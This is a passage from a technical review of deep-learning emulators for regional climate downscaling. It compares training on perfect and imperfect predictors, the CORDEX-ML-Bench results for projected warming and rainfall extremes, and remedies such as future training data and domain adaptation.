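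Most of this advantage disappears in practical use. An emulator is useful where no RCM simulation exists, so it has to run on the GCM's fields. Baño-Medina and colleagues ran the network trained on perfect predictors on the driving GCM's raw fields. Its daily error rose slightly above that of the network trained on imperfect predictors, and it had large seasonal biases. Shifting the GCM's monthly means to match the coarsened RCM made these biases smaller overall than the other network's, but it did not restore the daily accuracy, because a shift in the mean cannot add a cold spell that the GCM did not simulate.

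Doury and colleagues found the same kind of bias with their U-Net. With coarsened ALADIN63 fields from a scenario not used in training, the U-Net reproduced the RCM almost perfectly. With CNRM-CM5's own fields, it was on average 0.96 °C too warm for 2006–2025, probably in part because the GCM's air was warmer than the RCM's. It also projected 0.27 °C less warming than the RCM by the end of the century. Doury and colleagues attributed about 0.19 °C of this difference to the GCM, which warmed less than the RCM, and about 0.07 °C to the U-Net itself.

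Whether such differences are errors depends on why the two models disagree. If the RCM alters the large-scale weather because it represents mountains better, a good emulator should reproduce the change. If the two models use inconsistent physics or different assumptions about air pollution, an emulator that follows the GCM may in effect correct the RCM. Baño-Medina and colleagues cite research in which the disagreement almost vanished when both models used the same external forcings. When a transfer test uses the RCM as the truth, every departure from it counts as a failure, whatever the cause.

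### Fine detail that survives the averaging

Perfect predictors can also be too informative. Averaging an RCM's fields over cells 150 km wide leaves a trace of the RCM's mountains and coasts that a GCM's fields lack. A network can learn to use this trace, which is then absent when the network is applied to the GCM.

Doury and colleagues tried to remove it by smoothing the coarsened fields with a moving average over 3 by 3 cells. They also trained a version without smoothing, which was slightly better with perfect predictors (an error of 0.76 °C instead of 0.82 °C) but clearly worse with GCM predictors. With GCM predictors, the unsmoothed version reproduced 83% of the RCM's daily variance at the worst grid points, compared with 95% for the smoothed version, and its map of projected warming had a correlation of 0.72 with the RCM's, instead of 0.98.

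Adding coarse surface temperature to the predictors had a similar effect. It improved the scores with perfect predictors, but with GCM predictors the emulator's daily variance ranged from 83% to 120% of the RCM's, compared with 95% to 106% without surface temperature. In both cases, testing only with perfect predictors would have favored the worse design.

### How an emulator learns one GCM's errors

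A simple example shows why a network trained on one GCM's raw fields can work well with that GCM and fail with another. Suppose the ground in an RCM is always 6 °C warmer than the air above it. GCM A's air is 1 °C colder than the air in the RCM simulation it drives, while GCM B's air is 1 °C warmer than the air in the RCM simulation it drives. Both emulators in the table were trained on GCM A. All values are in °C.

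| | GCM A | GCM B |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature in the GCM | 9 | 8 |
| Air temperature in the RCM, coarsened | 10 | 7 |
| Local temperature in the RCM (the target) | 16 | 13 |
| Emulator trained on perfect predictors, given GCM air | 15 | 14 |
| Emulator trained on imperfect predictors, given GCM air | 16 | 15 |

The emulator trained on perfect predictors learns to add 6 °C, which is the RCM's true local relation. The one trained on imperfect predictors learns to add 7 °C, of which 6 °C is the local relation and 1 °C compensates for GCM A's cold air. Its output is exact for GCM A. For GCM B, whose input is already too warm, the extra degree raises the error to 2 °C.

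More generally, let *d* be the GCM's air temperature minus the RCM's. When both emulators learn from GCM A and then receive GCM B's fields, their errors are

perfect predictors: *d*_B

imperfect predictors: *d*_B − *d*_A

Imperfect training therefore transfers better if all GCMs differ from the RCM in the same way, for example because the RCM is too cold whichever GCM drives it, and worse if the differences have opposite signs. Baño-Medina and colleagues found opposite signs for two GCMs that drove ALADIN63. NorESM1-M had colder air than its RCM simulation, and CNRM-CM5 had warmer air. Across the pairs of GCMs they tried, the errors usually had a similar geographical pattern with perfect and imperfect predictors but were smaller with perfect ones. The sign of the errors reversed when they swapped the training and test GCMs.

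Adjusting the new GCM's fields to fit the training data makes the predictions worse. If GCM B's air is warmed to match the training data, both emulators in the table return 16 °C, which is 3 °C above the target. Cooling GCM B's air by 1 °C would correct the emulator trained on perfect predictors. But calculating that figure requires an RCM simulation driven by GCM B, which the emulator is meant to avoid.

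Perfect prognosis has an easier task here than RCM emulation. All GCMs are meant to simulate the same real climate, so their historical fields should match the reanalysis on average, and it makes sense to adjust them when they do not. An RCM emulator has a different target for every GCM. Poor transfer between GCMs in emulator tests therefore overstates the harm to expect when perfect prognosis uses adjusted predictors. The tests are a better guide to the effect of errors that the adjustment leaves in place, such as too little blocking or a weak relation between heat and dryness, because reanalysis training data do not contain those errors either.

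### Which inputs the networks rely on

Networks trained on imperfect predictors can learn more than a constant offset. Baño-Medina and colleagues examined this with saliency maps, which show how much each input contributes to a prediction. Their method, integrated gradients, changes the input in small steps from a neutral starting point to the day's actual fields and adds up how the output responds to each input value at every step. They converted the size of each contribution to a percentage and averaged the maps over the training period.

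The networks trained on perfect predictors relied mainly on temperature and humidity near each location. Maps of the influential areas were almost the same whichever GCM drove the RCM, and they differed from place to place, as they should if each location responds to the air above it. With imperfect predictors, the influential areas were often spread out or displaced, and they changed from one GCM to another. NorESM1-M gave the least plausible maps, while those for CNRM-CM5 and MPI-ESM-LR were closer to the maps from perfect predictors.

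Baño-Medina and colleagues attribute this to the weaker daily match between GCM and RCM. If the GCM's air over Poland poorly predicts the RCM's temperature there, training can lower the error by using correlations from elsewhere in the domain. Some of these correlations may have arisen by chance in one simulation and would not recur in another GCM.

However, the networks trained on perfect predictors had sensible maps and still made errors with new GCMs, because they applied a sound local relation to air that was warmer or colder than the RCM's. The maps are also weak evidence about extrapolation, because they show only how strongly an input matters, not whether the output rises by the right amount when the input warms.

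Researchers have disagreed about which approach to prefer. Van der Meer, de Roda Husman and Lhermitte, in *Deep Learning Regional Climate Model Emulators*, compared them for the surface mass balance of Antarctic ice, roughly the snow it gains minus what it loses at the surface. The emulator trained on perfect predictors was accurate with coarsened RCM fields, but with GCM fields it preserved the mismatch between the two models and gave values that were too low. According to Baño-Medina and colleagues, this study and another recommended imperfect training on the basis of standard scores. A network gets better scores by learning to correct the GCM it was trained on, and that correction is useful for new periods or scenarios from the same GCM but risky for any other GCM.

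### Tests with unseen GCMs since 2025

Baño-Medina and colleagues proposed two ways to improve transfer. Researchers could train on an RCM driven by reanalysis, which removes the GCM's bias but limits the training data to the present climate. Or they could train on several GCMs at once, which exposes the network to different biases but would probably make it less accurate for each GCM.

*EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2025) took the second route for central Europe. It trained a generative emulator on three GCMs, each downscaled by two or three RCMs, and split the task into two steps. The first step turns the GCM's fields into coarse RCM fields at nearly the same resolution, so it handles only the differences between the models. The second adds the fine detail.

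Splitting the emulation into two steps helps to locate the transfer problem. When the team trained the emulator without the label that identifies the RCM, the error grew mainly in the first step and barely changed in the second. Different pairs of models thus differ mostly in the large-scale weather and much less in how local temperature and rain follow from it. This fits the saliency maps, which were stable when training used only RCM fields.

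The team also tried giving the emulator a label identifying the GCM that produced its input. The label brought no improvement, so they left it out, which lets the emulator run on GCMs outside the training data.

In *Rapid emulation of Regional Climate Models via deep learning for impact studies*, Pravia-Sarabia and Montávez report preliminary results in which the spread of their emulated projections matched that of the original CORDEX simulations. But for pairs of GCM and RCM that were not in the training data, the emulator deviated systematically from the corresponding RCM run. A user who looks only at the ensemble spread could therefore miss errors in the individual projections.

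Much of the newest work has yet to run the harder test, which uses raw GCM fields as predictors. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) trains and tests rainfall emulators with perfect predictors only, to keep differences between the GCM and the RCM out of the comparison. The forty-model benchmark of Rampal and colleagues includes a second GCM for each of its three regions, but its first results use perfect predictors from the GCM used in training. They expect larger errors with raw GCM fields and do not yet know whether the models will rank in the same order. Generative models may perform better with such fields, according to earlier work that they cite, but nobody has tested this across many models and regions.

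In a review published in December 2026, Rampal and colleagues report that some studies found better transfer with perfect predictors, for the reason shown in the table, and they call for further testing. They also suggest a network that computes each day's regional weather from the previous day's and receives GCM data only at the edges of the region. Like an RCM, this network would develop its own weather inside the region, so its training would no longer depend on the GCM and RCM matching there each day.

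### Is a linear method better for temperature?

Hernanz Lázaro and colleagues concluded that simple linear methods might be more appropriate than deep learning for variables such as temperature, which have a marked climate-change signal and a strong linear relation to the predictors. The evidence supports this only for models that train solely on the past and then have to extrapolate. The conclusion is consistent with the group's one-predictor experiment and their earlier pseudo-reality test over Spain.

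In a more extreme example from an overlapping region, Doury and colleagues retrained their U-Net on 1951–2005 alone and tested it with perfect predictors under a moderate emissions scenario. It reproduced only 30% of the RCM's warming, and its cold bias grew from 0.3 °C in 2006–2025 to 1.3 °C in 2080–2100.

In the Pyrenees experiment, by contrast, the average temperature remained accurate. The way the inputs were prepared may explain the difference. Doury and colleagues rescale each day's maps by their own mean and standard deviation, which removes the warming from them. The network receives information about warming through a separate list of 43 numbers, which includes the daily mean of every field and the total effect of greenhouse gases. In the late 21st century, the greenhouse gas value is outside the 1951–2005 range every day, so the network has to extrapolate even in mild weather. Doury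 and colleagues did not test this explanation. They warned that other statistical methods would not necessarily perform as badly, so a poor result from one U-Net does not show how well deep learning works in general.

Other networks have extrapolated better, including the convolutional networks in South America and DeepESD over Spain. But nearly all of the forty models in the benchmark underestimated the warming of the hottest day when trained only on past data, so the Pyrenees result was not an isolated failure.

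Linear regression also exaggerated summer warming in Argentina, and using it did not prevent errors when the GCM changed in the Pyrenees. With a linear method, a constant bias in the GCM's air does cancel in the climate-change signal, as in the European example. But the cancellation fails if the bias changes, as it did with CNRM-CM5, whose excess warmth relative to ALADIN63 shrank in the future.

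The case for linear methods is weaker still when the training data include the future. Doury and colleagues trained their U-Net and a linear regression on the same simulation of 1950–2100, and the U-Net did better on most measures, with smaller daily errors and more accurate maps. The regression reproduced the pattern of warming over mountains especially poorly. The comparison somewhat favoured the U-Net, which received complete maps, while the regression used only the nearest coarse grid cell for each location. Even so, the results show that the choice between the two methods depends on the training period as well as the variable.

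Combining a linear model with a neural network may be more useful than choosing between them. The forty-model benchmark includes EnScale-linex, a version of EnScale that first fits a linear model and then uses the network only for the residuals. When training only on past data, its developers also remove the trend from the network's predictors, so that the linear model represents the warming and the network's inputs stay closer to those it was trained on. AEMET's combination of regression and analogues for Spain uses a similar idea. Both methods assume that the residuals will behave in a warmer climate as they do now, which may not hold where soils dry out.

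## Forty models in three regions: what historical-only training does to projected warming

The experiments described so far tested a few networks at a time, usually in one region, so a shortfall in projected warming could be due to one team's design. For CORDEX-ML-Bench, Rampal and colleagues gave 13 research institutions the same training data for the European Alps, southern Africa and New Zealand, and scored the 40 models that the institutions submitted.

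The models cover 21 designs, including several U-Nets, DeepESD, boosted decision trees and diffusion models. Most teams submitted each design with and without a map of surface elevation as an extra input. The versions with elevation have names ending in "-orog" (for orography).

### One simulated climate, two training periods

The models estimate daily maximum temperature and rainfall on a grid of about 10 km. Their inputs are temperature, humidity, geopotential and two wind components at 850, 700 and 500 hPa, a total of 15 fields on a 2° grid (about 200 km). The benchmark is a pseudo-reality test with perfect predictors, based on one regional climate model (RCM) simulation per region.

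| Region | RCM | GCM used for training | Future scenario | Second GCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | ALADIN63 | CNRM-CM5 | RCP8.5 | MPI-ESM-LR |
| Southern Africa | CCAM | ACCESS-CM2 | SSP3-7.0 | NorESM2-MM |
| New Zealand | CCAM | ACCESS-CM2 | SSP3-7.0 | EC-Earth3 |

The Alps pair is the one that Doury and colleagues emulated. CCAM is a global model with a finer mesh over the region of interest, and it nudges its large-scale weather towards that of the driving GCM. The second GCM in each region is used only for transfer tests.

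Every team trained its models under two conditions. The historical-only models trained on 1961–1980, a setup that imitates perfect prognosis, and the emulators trained on the same 20 years plus 2080–2099. All models then downscaled 1981–2010 and 2041–2060, which neither training set contains. The historical-only models have to extrapolate to 2041–2060, while the emulators only have to interpolate because that period lies between their two training periods.

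Rampal and colleagues gave the teams only the coarse predictors for the test periods and withheld the RCM's local values until the evaluation. This prevented teams from tuning their models to match those values, a risk when researchers test their own networks on data they already have.

Training on 1961–1980 requires a longer extrapolation than most real applications do. The midpoint of that period is 80 years before the midpoint of 2041–2060, compared with 55 years for a network trained on ERA5 from 1980 to 2010, as in the Spanish study. The longer gap makes the benchmark a harder test, although its perfect predictors make it easier in another respect.

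### The hottest day of the year

In the RCM simulations, the hottest day of the year (TXx) warms by 2.27 °C in the Alps, 2.74 °C in southern Africa and 2.26 °C in New Zealand between 1981–2000 and 2041–2060. Nearly all the historical-only models projected less warming than the RCMs in all three regions, and most projected between 1.5 and 2.0 °C.

Rampal and colleagues estimate the shortfall at roughly 0.3–0.8 °C, depending on the region. In the Alps and New Zealand, this is between an eighth and a third of the warming. This range is harder to reconcile with the southern Africa results, where a projection of 1.5 °C would be more than 1.2 °C too low. Either most models there projected at least 1.9 °C, or the shortfall was larger than the stated range.

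The emulators did much better. Most came within 0.1–0.3 °C of the RCM's warming in every region, and the errors in their maps of the warming varied much less from model to model.

The historical-only models produced maps with a broadly plausible geographical pattern, so a user would not have noticed from the maps that the models underestimated warming. Even the highest-ranked of these models did so. The underestimation grew when Rampal and colleagues extended the evaluation to 2080–2099, as it did for the U-Net in Spain.

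This is firmer evidence than the Spanish projections, which could be compared only with the GCM. The benchmark's reference is the local temperature that the network was supposed to reproduce, from the same simulation as the predictors, so such a shortfall is an error of the network.

The 40 models provide fewer than 40 independent confirmations, because many entries are pairs that differ only in the elevation map, some teams submitted several related designs, and two of the three regions use the same RCM and GCM. Even so, the models included networks as different as a vision transformer and a small dense network, all trained on the same 20 years, and hardly any recovered the full warming.

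None of the entries is a plain linear regression, so the benchmark cannot show whether a linear method would suit temperature better, as the Pyrenees experiment suggested it might. The closest entry is EnScale-linex, whose first step is linear.

### An emulator that still warmed too little

One model, ResGAN-orog, projected too little warming despite training on future years. It gave 1.63 °C in the Alps and 1.43 °C in New Zealand, or 72% and 63% of the RCM's warming. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces maps, a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the first is trained to make its maps harder to distinguish. In ResGAN, a U-Net first predicts the average local temperature, and the GAN then adds random departures from it.

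Extrapolation is an unlikely cause, because the test period lies between the two training periods. ResGAN-orog was also too hot in 1981–2000 in all three regions, and this high baseline explains part of its weak warming signal.

Earth Sciences New Zealand, which submitted ResGAN, also entered a version with a different learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) and, for temperature, a different activation function. This "leaky" ReLU halves negative values rather than setting them to zero, which keeps the network closer to linear. Rampal and colleagues name only ResGAN-orog as the main exception, but the benchmark did not vary the activation function on its own, so the effect of that change is unknown.

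### Why nobody would notice the shortfall in a real projection

A real projection has no reference to check for a missing half degree of warming, and random fluctuations easily hide it. Rampal, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Downscaling with AI reveals the large role of internal variability*, used a GAN to downscale 40 runs of one GCM, ACCESS-ESM1-5, over New Zealand. The runs shared the same emissions and differed only in initial state. The projected change in the hottest day of a decade from 1986–2005 to 2080–2099, averaged over the country's land area, differed by up to 4 °C between runs.

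With this much spread, a user who sees one run cannot tell whether low warming comes from the network's weak response or from a cool sequence of years. Averaging many runs removes the random variation but not the network's underestimate, so a large ensemble from a model trained only on historical data could give a narrow range of warming that is too low.

The benchmark does not include daily minimum temperature as a target, so it provides no evidence about the coldest night of the year (TNn). The shortfall in TXx does not necessarily apply to TNn, because cold nights require less extrapolation in a warmer climate.

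### The wettest day of the year

The benchmark measures rainfall extremes by Rx1day, the largest one-day total of the year. In the RCM simulations, Rx1day increases by 7.5% in the Alps, 18.2% in southern Africa and 18.5% in New Zealand. Most historical-only models projected increases of only 2–8%.

Two U-Nets missed most of the change or got its sign wrong. Rossby-UNet projected a decrease of about 2.5% in both southern Africa and New Zealand. CNRM-UNeT, a relative of the emulator by Doury and colleagues, projected increases of 4.0% and 0.6%. ResGAN-v2 projected the largest changes among the examples shown, with 6.4% in the Alps, 13.0% in New Zealand and 23.3% in southern Africa. The southern Africa figure exceeds the reference, so the paper's statement that every model fell well short in every region is too strong.

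Training on future years raised the projected increase by about five percentage points, but most models still projected too small an increase, particularly in southern Africa and New Zealand. Grid-point errors in the change fell only slightly, from 11–27% for historical-only models to 10–22% for emulators.

Those errors are hard to interpret because the change in Rx1day is noisy. Suppose precipitation on the wettest day of the year at one grid point has a year-to-year standard deviation of 35% of its average. A 20-year mean then has a standard error of about 8%, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 11%, which is more than the reference change in the Alps. The coarse predictors determine the general weather on each day but not exactly where thunderstorm rain falls, so no network can reproduce all of this noise. A smooth map with too little change may score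 as well as a realistic one.

### Good historical scores, poor future ones

The benchmark has several scores for each variable. For temperature, they include the daily error, the errors in mean temperature and TXx, the overlap between the predicted and simulated distributions, and year-to-year variability. Rampal and colleagues ranked the models on each score and combined the ranks.

Among the historical-only models, the temperature ranking for 1981–2000 poorly predicted the ranking for 2041–2060. Some models fell from near the top to near the bottom on TXx or on the overlap of distributions, and others did the reverse, with no apparent pattern. The emulators' ranking barely changed between the two periods. A team that trained only on historical data and chose its model by historical skill could have picked one of the worst for the future.

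The ranking of the temperature models probably changed easily because their errors in the historical test were close together. Most emulators had TXx errors below 2 °C in that test, and the best had errors of 0.3–0.9 °C. The historical-only models gave similar results. An additional error of 0.3–0.8 °C from extrapolation is large compared with the differences between models.

The models' rainfall rankings were stable between the periods, even for models trained only on historical data. Errors in Rx1day differed by nearly a factor of ten across models, so the added error from extrapolation seldom changed their order. The same models underestimated the increase in heavy rain, so stable rankings do not show that they are reliable.

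A good score in the future period can also mislead, because errors may cancel. In the following example the reference TXx rises by 2.3 °C, and each network's error is the same everywhere on the map.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| TXx bias in 1981–2000 | −0.2 °C | +0.6 °C |
| Share of the warming reproduced | 80% | 70% |
| Projected warming | 1.84 °C | 1.61 °C |
| TXx bias in 2041–2060 | −0.66 °C | −0.09 °C |

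Network A is better in the historical period and has the better climate-change signal, but Network B has by far the smaller error in 2041–2060 because its warm bias happens to offset its weak warming for a few decades. By the end of the century, the bias would no longer be large enough to offset the weak warming. ResGAN-orog also combines a historical warm bias with a weak signal.

Only the climate-change signal distinguishes the two errors. Rampal and colleagues include the error in this signal among their core measures and call it one of the most important tests of whether a model is fit for use. However, they left it out of the combined ranking because it did not distinguish well between models for Rx1day. It did for TXx, so a ranking for temperature could have included it. In the published ranking, a model can come first overall and still project too little warming, as the leading historical-only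 models did.

### Generative and deterministic models

Deterministic models produce one map per day, but the teams supplied five or ten per day from each generative model. Rampal and colleagues calculated TXx and Rx1day separately for each series of maps and then averaged the results. Averaging the maps first would have weakened the extremes, much as training on squared error does.

The generative models were clearly better for rainfall, especially on Rx1day, fine spatial detail and the distribution of daily amounts. Their advantage was largest in southern Africa, where much of the summer rain falls from thunderstorms. In the emulator tests there, a small dense network, ANN-orog, had an error of 75 mm a day in Rx1day, compared with 12.5 mm for the diffusion model RCMGEM-mv-orog.

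For temperature, the gap was much smaller, and some deterministic models were competitive. Two of them, Prithvi-UNet-orog and ParamUNET, ranked near the top among the historical-only models. RCMGEM-mv-orog was the most consistent entry, ranking first or second for both variables in every test.

The difference between temperature and rainfall fits the decomposition of variance from the Spanish case. The coarse atmosphere determines most of the local temperature, which leaves sampling little missing variability to restore, but it determines much less of the local rainfall. Sampling did not correct the response to warming. RCMGEM-mv-orog had a realistic spread but still underestimated the warming of TXx when trained only on historical data.

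For rainfall extremes, a generative design may also improve the projected change. Rampal, Gibson and colleagues (2024), in *On the Extrapolation of Generative Adversarial Networks for downscaling precipitation extremes*, studied the 99.5th percentile of daily rainfall over New Zealand, which increased in their RCM by about 5.8% per degree of warming. After training on a future climate, the GAN reproduced 97% of this increase, compared with 65% for a deterministic network. A GAN trained only on historical data reproduced 77%. In the benchmark, the historical-only ResGAN-v2 reproduced 71% of the increase over New Zealand in Rx1day, a related measure.

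Generative models did not always simulate extremes well. Some that use CorrDiff, which adds a diffusion step to a regression network, underestimated heavy rain. One of them, CorrDiff-TW1, ranked near the bottom for temperature after historical-only training but among the top four after training on future years. Prithvi-UNet ranked near the top of the historical-only models with elevation as an input and near the bottom without it. In these cases the training data or a single input mattered more than whether the model was generative or deterministic.

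The comparison is also uncontrolled, because each team chose its own loss, data rescaling, training time and rule for selecting a checkpoint. Several teams had developed their models for other purposes, such as weather forecasting. A model's rank therefore depends partly on how much it was tuned for this task. The fairest comparisons are between models that share a component, such as ParamUNET and ParamDiffusion-orog, a diffusion model that starts from ParamUNET's predictions.

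Greater skill required more computing. The diffusion model RCMGEM-mv-orog needs 20–40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor to downscale a year, while ResGAN, EnScale and most deterministic models need at most ten seconds. An ensemble of 15,000 simulated years would take the diffusion model about 200 to 400 days on that processor, whereas ResGAN has downscaled an ensemble of similar size in less than a day. Researchers who want many runs to sample rare heat may therefore accept a less accurate model, provided it has the right climate-change signal.

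AEMET selected boosted trees for its rainfall projections in Spain. In the benchmark, XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, was among the lower-ranked rainfall models and systematically underestimated extreme amounts, even when its training data included future years. The Spanish projections use different data and predictors, but this result is a reason to check their heaviest rainfall carefully.

### Warmer years or simply more years?

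The emulators trained on a warmer climate, but also on 40 years of data, twice as much as the historical-only models had. The larger sample could by itself improve their results for the hottest days.

Rampal and colleagues expect the number of years to explain some of the difference but not all of it. If 20 years were too few, they argue, the historical-only models should also have done worse in 1981–2000, but most models had similar scores for that period under both conditions.

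This argument is reasonable but indirect. The additional years come from a much warmer climate, so they would improve the scores for 1981–2000 less than 20 more historical years would. Most of the scores also summarise thousands of ordinary days, whereas a 20-year record contains only 20 values of TXx at each grid point. A model could therefore have enough data to reproduce ordinary days but too little to reproduce TXx.

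Two more training sets would separate the effect of including warmer years from the effect of having more data. One would contain 40 historical years, and the other would contain 20 years, half from the past and half from the future. If the warmer years are what matters, the mixed set should give nearly the right warming despite its smaller size, and the long historical set should still underestimate the warming.

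For temperature, existing evidence suggests that warmer training data matter more than a longer training record. The U-Net that Doury and colleagues trained on 1951–2005 missed most of the later warming, even though it had 55 historical years to learn from, more than any model in the benchmark. Its unusual inputs may also have contributed.

For rainfall extremes, the number of years probably matters more. In their review of machine learning in CORDEX, Rampal and colleagues cite research showing that the length of training needed varied with the model and the measure, and that rainfall extremes needed longer records. Heavy rain falls on few days and varies greatly from place to place, so 20 years at one location contain little information about it. This may be one reason the emulators still underestimated the increase in Rx1day after training on 40 years.

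The emulators' success with TXx also has a narrow scope. They were trained on the end of a simulation and tested on its middle, with the same GCM, RCM and emissions, which is the easiest form of interpolation. Their success shows that the networks can represent the warming, and that the historical-only models lacked the data to learn it.

### Raw predictors and unseen global models

Rampal and colleagues say their results are probably a lower bound on the errors in operational use, where raw GCM fields match the local temperatures less closely. Perfect-prognosis training adds further errors, because interpolated station records and reanalysis are less consistent with each other than two versions of one simulation are. Rampal and colleagues therefore expect historical-only models to extrapolate worse with real observations.

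Rampal and colleagues list harder tests on the project's public page that use raw GCM fields, a second driving GCM or, for the emulators, both. The first results don't cover any of these tests.

The 2025 study of internal variability over New Zealand gives a partial preview. Its GAN, trained on one GCM–RCM pair, was first tested against RCM simulations driven by three GCMs, two of which were not used in training. With the GCMs' own data as input, the GAN reproduced the differences between the three simulations in mean summer warming and in hot extremes, averaged over land. Its maps of the changes also agreed reasonably well with those from the simulations.

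Rampal and colleagues then applied the GAN to a wider set of GCMs that had no matching RCM runs. Its historical skill varied considerably, partly because it inherited GCM biases such as air that was too cold at 500 hPa. Its regional warming correlated well with each GCM's climate sensitivity, the long-term global warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The network had evidently not learned one fixed amount of warming from its training simulation.

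Two unseen GCMs are a small sample, and the earlier dynamical downscaling project had selected them partly for their realistic circulation. The RCM in these simulations was CCAM, which nudges its large-scale weather towards the GCM's. CCAM's daily weather should therefore match the GCM's more closely than in a conventional limited-area simulation, which should make the GAN's task easier than it would be with ALADIN63 over the Alps.

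With raw GCM predictors, the diffusion emulator of British rainfall in *Machine learning emulation of precipitation from km-scale UK regional climate simulations* (2024) reproduced the RCM's rainfall statistics well and captured the main features of the change over the 21st century, but made some errors in the size of that change.

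## Adding future simulations to the training data

The benchmark's historical-only models trained on 20 years that were much cooler than the climate they had to project. Rasmus Benestad of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute considers this the core problem of machine learning in climate downscaling. In *Artificial intelligence and downscaling global climate model future projections*, he argues that global warming by definition changes the conditions that produced the training data, so past data do not represent the climate in which the network will be used. He compares this to training a rainfall forecasting model on winter weather and using it in summer. Researchers raised the same doubt at an open meeting of CORDEX's science advisers in Hamburg in November 2025.

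Benestad distinguishes extrapolation from a change in the relation between the large-scale atmosphere and local weather. In his view, bias adjustment solves neither problem because the weakness is in the network's training data.

He prefers to downscale the statistics of the weather instead of each day's weather. For rainfall, this means estimating the share of wet days and the average amount on a wet day at each place, then using standard formulas to calculate the probability of heavy rain. The predictors are large-scale patterns computed jointly from observation-based and GCM data, which should reduce the mismatch between the two. The method answers only part of his objection, because although the probability formulas hold in any climate, the coefficients that link their parameters to the atmosphere are still estimated from past data.

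Benestad accepts that emulators can accurately reproduce simulated changes, including those in heavy rain, if their training data contain future periods. Training on future periods is the most direct answer to his objection. Other researchers have tried to get a similar benefit with little or no information about the future.

### A Swedish U-Net and the limit at 2 °C

*Can ML-based statistical downscaling models reliably extrapolate into the future?* (Ivanov, Fuentes Franco and Koenigk, 2026) describes a U-Net for Europe developed at the Swedish Meteorological and Hydrological Institute. The researchers trained it on reanalysis alone and applied it to EC-Earth3-Veg, the GCM used in the Spanish projections. They compared its output with simulations in which the regional climate model HCLIM downscaled the same GCM.

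Under SSP1-2.6, a low-emissions scenario, the U-Net performed about as well as HCLIM up to 2100, with warming similar in amount, seasonal timing and spatial pattern. Under the high-emissions SSP3-7.0, its warming began to differ from that of both HCLIM and the GCM once the region was about 2 °C warmer than the training conditions, typically between 2060 and 2080. The difference was largest in summer, while the winter trends stayed close.

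The analogue method showed a similar seasonal contrast in Argentina, where it performed poorly in warmer summers but not in warmer winters. Drying soils may add to the summer difference.

The 2 °C figure refers to regional warming and does not establish a safe limit for extremes. The good result under SSP1-2.6 is weak evidence because low emissions require little extrapolation, and testing only that scenario would have revealed no problems.

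Ivanov and colleagues then added some future regional data to the training set, and the U-Net reproduced HCLIM's long-term warming and seasonal pattern even under SSP3-7.0. The U-Net could therefore represent the warming once it had examples, as the benchmark's emulators did after training on 2080–2099. In their conference abstract, they describe the original divergence as modest but don't report its size or direction, or how many future years they added. If a few years are enough, one short RCM run could support the downscaling of many GCM simulations, but if the network needs several decades, it would save much less computation.

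Of the remedies covered here, only training on complete pairs of coarse and local future fields can teach a network how the relation between the two changes. For example, a regional climate model simulates how dry ground heats the air, so its future simulations include that effect as the model represents it. Future pairs do not remove the global climate model's historical biases. The Swedish team avoided that problem by using EC-Earth3-Veg data that they describe as unbiased.

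### A hotter archive for the analogue method

Simulated future years can also help the analogue method, which cannot return a temperature above the highest in its archive. In *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes*, Effenberger, Roemer and colleagues (2026) built an archive that contains summers hotter than any on record. They wanted local detail for 3,600 simulated heatwaves around Paris, but running an RCM on all of them would have taken too much computing. The heatwaves came from ensemble boosting, in which researchers restart a GCM several days before a simulated extreme, with tiny changes in humidity, and collect the different outcomes.

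Researchers trained a version of EnScale on eight GCM–RCM pairs under a very high emissions scenario, leaving out 2030–2039. They generated 100 versions of each summer in that decade for each pair, or 8,000 summers in total. They matched every boosted heatwave with the emulated five-day spell that had the most similar temperature map, considering only spells whose intensity in Paris was within 0.1 °C of the heatwave's.

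This procedure also avoids applying the emulator to CESM2, the GCM that produced the boosted heatwaves. CESM2 was not in the training data, and the saved output lacked some of the emulator's predictors. Matching finished maps requires only temperature, but two heatwaves with similar temperature maps can have different winds and humidity.

Effenberger and colleagues compared the hottest five-day spell from each of the eight RCM simulations with random groups of eight emulated heatwaves. A statistical test found no difference, but with only eight events it could have missed a moderate difference. The emulator produced slightly too much rain on hot days.

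### Domain adaptation with coarse future fields only

Few GCM simulations have a matching RCM run, but the coarse future fields are always available because they are what the user wants to downscale. Wang and colleagues use these fields in training through domain adaptation, which trains a network on input-output pairs from one setting and inputs alone from another.

Their experiment covers daily near-surface temperature over the contiguous United States. The network receives the GCM's own surface temperature on a 2° grid and estimates the RCM's temperature on a 0.5° grid, with fine maps of elevation and land as additional inputs. It trains on complete pairs from 1951–2005. The test periods are 2006–2040, 2041–2070 and 2071–2099 under RCP8.5. The algorithm has six steps:

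1. An encoder made of convolutional layers turns the coarse temperature map into 128 feature maps, the network's internal description of the day.
2. The rest of the network enlarges these maps, combines them with elevation and coastline, and calculates a correction *r* for each fine grid cell. The prediction is *ŷ* = interpolated GCM temperature + *r*.
3. For a batch of historical days, training compares *ŷ* with the RCM's temperature and calculates the squared error.
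4. The encoder also processes a batch of future days, for which training has no local temperatures. A small classifier averages each feature map over the whole domain and uses the 128 averages to estimate whether a day is historical or future.
5. Training changes the classifier to make its estimates more accurate and the encoder to make them less accurate. A gradient reversal layer between the two makes this possible. It passes the features on unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient, the signal that directs changes to the weights, by −*λ*.
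6. After training, the researchers discard the classifier and run the rest of the network on the future fields.

The total loss is

*L* = *L*_sup + *α* *L*_align

where *L*_sup is the squared error on historical days and *L*_align is the classifier's error. Wang and colleagues set *α* to 0.0005, so alignment has only a weak influence. They raise *λ* from 0 to 1 according to 2/(1 + e^(−10*p*)) − 1, where *p* is the completed fraction of training. It reaches 0.99 halfway through, so the network begins learning to downscale before alignment takes full effect.

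All settings were selected using historical data, with 1995–2005 treated as the future period. The regional climate model's future temperatures were used only for the final evaluation. The method requires a separate network for each future period.

The aim is for the encoder to produce similar features for a day in 2085 and a day in 1985, so that the later layers of the network do not have to extrapolate. The interpolated GCM temperature then supplies the warming. This approach assumes that the correction *r* behaves in the future as it did in the past.

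The table gives the network's root mean square error, in °C, without and with domain adaptation. The percentage is the reduction in mean squared error.

| GCM and RCM | 2006–2040 | 2041–2070 | 2071–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanESM2, RCA4 | 2.13 → 2.04 (9%) | 2.16 → 2.04 (10%) | 2.24 → 2.09 (12%) |
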